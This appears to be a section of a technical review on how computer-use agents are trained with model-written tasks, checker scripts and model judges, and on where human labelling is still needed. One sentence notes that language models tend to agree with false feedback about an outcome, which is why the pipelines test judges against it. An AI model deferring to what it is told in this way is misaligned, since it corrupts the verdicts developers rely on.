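Developers can save some of this work by reusing attempts they need anyway. *ComputerSD* mentions GiGPO, which compares actions from different runs that passed through the same state. This needs no extra continuations, but it works only where runs overlap, and although most attempts at a task share the opening screen, few will share the 200th.

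### Writing checkers instead of verdicts

A person has to write a success script only once per task. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Wan and colleagues, each training run made 4,800 attempts at no more than 24 tasks, or at least 200 attempts per task on average. At five minutes per verdict, an annotator would spend about 17 hours on each task. A script that takes less time than that to write saves human work in the first training run, and developers can reuse it in later ones.

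Several projects now have models write the tasks and scripts too. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), coding agents produce the instruction, the computer's starting state and the reward function together, which previously required human experts. They also build mock web applications that a developer can reset and reuse. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates whole applications in twelve categories, then tests and repairs them through their graphical interfaces.

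Artificial applications are easy to reset, but they may not prepare an agent for real software. *CUA-Universe* (2026) raises this objection to generated web pages and starts from real applications instead, adding command-line tools so that an agent can combine typed commands with clicks. Gym-Anything also uses existing software and, according to *RecreationWorld* (2026), automates the set-up and checking of each program.

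Wang, Wu and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to check such tasks. Their system, WildAWM, invents a computer user with a job, contacts and ongoing projects. A coding agent then writes programs that fill that person's computer with several days of files, messages and application data. The system keeps a day's changes only if the program that made them produces the same state when run twice.

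The tasks require several kinds of work. In one task, the agent must write a script that ranks surge protectors against an equipment list, then put the best one in a shopping cart, save a note and message a colleague. Two products have identical specifications, so the agent must look at the pictures to find the one with a white body and a digital display.

Each task comes with a script that checks a list of yes-or-no conditions, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. Before accepting a task, the system has agents attempt it six times, including three attempts with hints. The script, a model judge that reads the run and an agent that inspects the computer must give the same verdict on every attempt. If they disagree, a model revises the script and the written criteria. Wang, Wu and colleagues also give false feedback about the outcome to test whether judgments hold up, because language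 models tend to agree with what they are told.

These checks should find many faulty scripts, especially those that reject an unexpected but valid solution. But as in OS-Shepherd's data, judges can agree and still be wrong. If both judges misread a requirement, the system will send back a correct script for revision. If the revision then introduces the judges' mistake, the script will repeat it on every training run.

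The pipeline produced 341 tasks, almost as many as the 369 in OSWorld. GPT-6 Astra solves about 60% of them, so they are hard enough for current open models to learn from. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen models only on these tasks and report substantial gains on eight outside benchmarks. Those gains suggest that most of the scripts are good enough for training, but they don't measure how many scripts are wrong.

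### What people still supply

None of these methods removes people entirely. The table shows where tasks, definitions of success and test results come from:

| Method | Tasks | What defines success | How researchers tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | Human-written goals | About 20 labelled runs, plus existing human and script verdicts | Human labels, and agents scored by OSWorld's scripts |
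| OS-Shepherd | Human-written and model-written goals | A written judging prompt | 1,019 human-labelled runs |
| WebSTAR | Existing web tasks | A written grading prompt | GPT-4o's verdicts, plus 100 steps graded by hand |
| ComputerSD | OSWorld tasks | OSWorld's scripts and a written labelling prompt | Official benchmark scripts |
| WildAWM | Model-written tasks about invented users | Model-written scripts | Eight outside benchmarks |

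Models have replaced human work most in writing the tasks. This also makes task sets easier to maintain, since tasks written by people go out of date. He, Chawla and colleagues started with 2,111 web tasks and had to drop 785 because the websites had changed, stopped working or blocked the agent. But a model that invents both the user and the request may leave out things that real users want, and its own checks won't reveal what is missing.

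Someone also has to define success, even if the definition fits on a page. OSReward's judging prompt counts a correct answer from memory as a failure, and ComputerSD's counts any repeated action as ineffective. Models then apply these rules to tens of thousands of runs or steps. An hour spent on the wording can therefore affect more labels than an hour of annotation, but a badly chosen rule affects just as many. Applied literally, ComputerSD's rule could penalize an agent for clicking cell B12 a second time to check its formula.

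Human test labels are the hardest to replace. If the same models label both the training data and the test data, a mistake they share will count as correct in both. Sun and colleagues used no human time to judge their 70,000 training runs, but spent about 800 hours on the 1,019 runs they used for testing.
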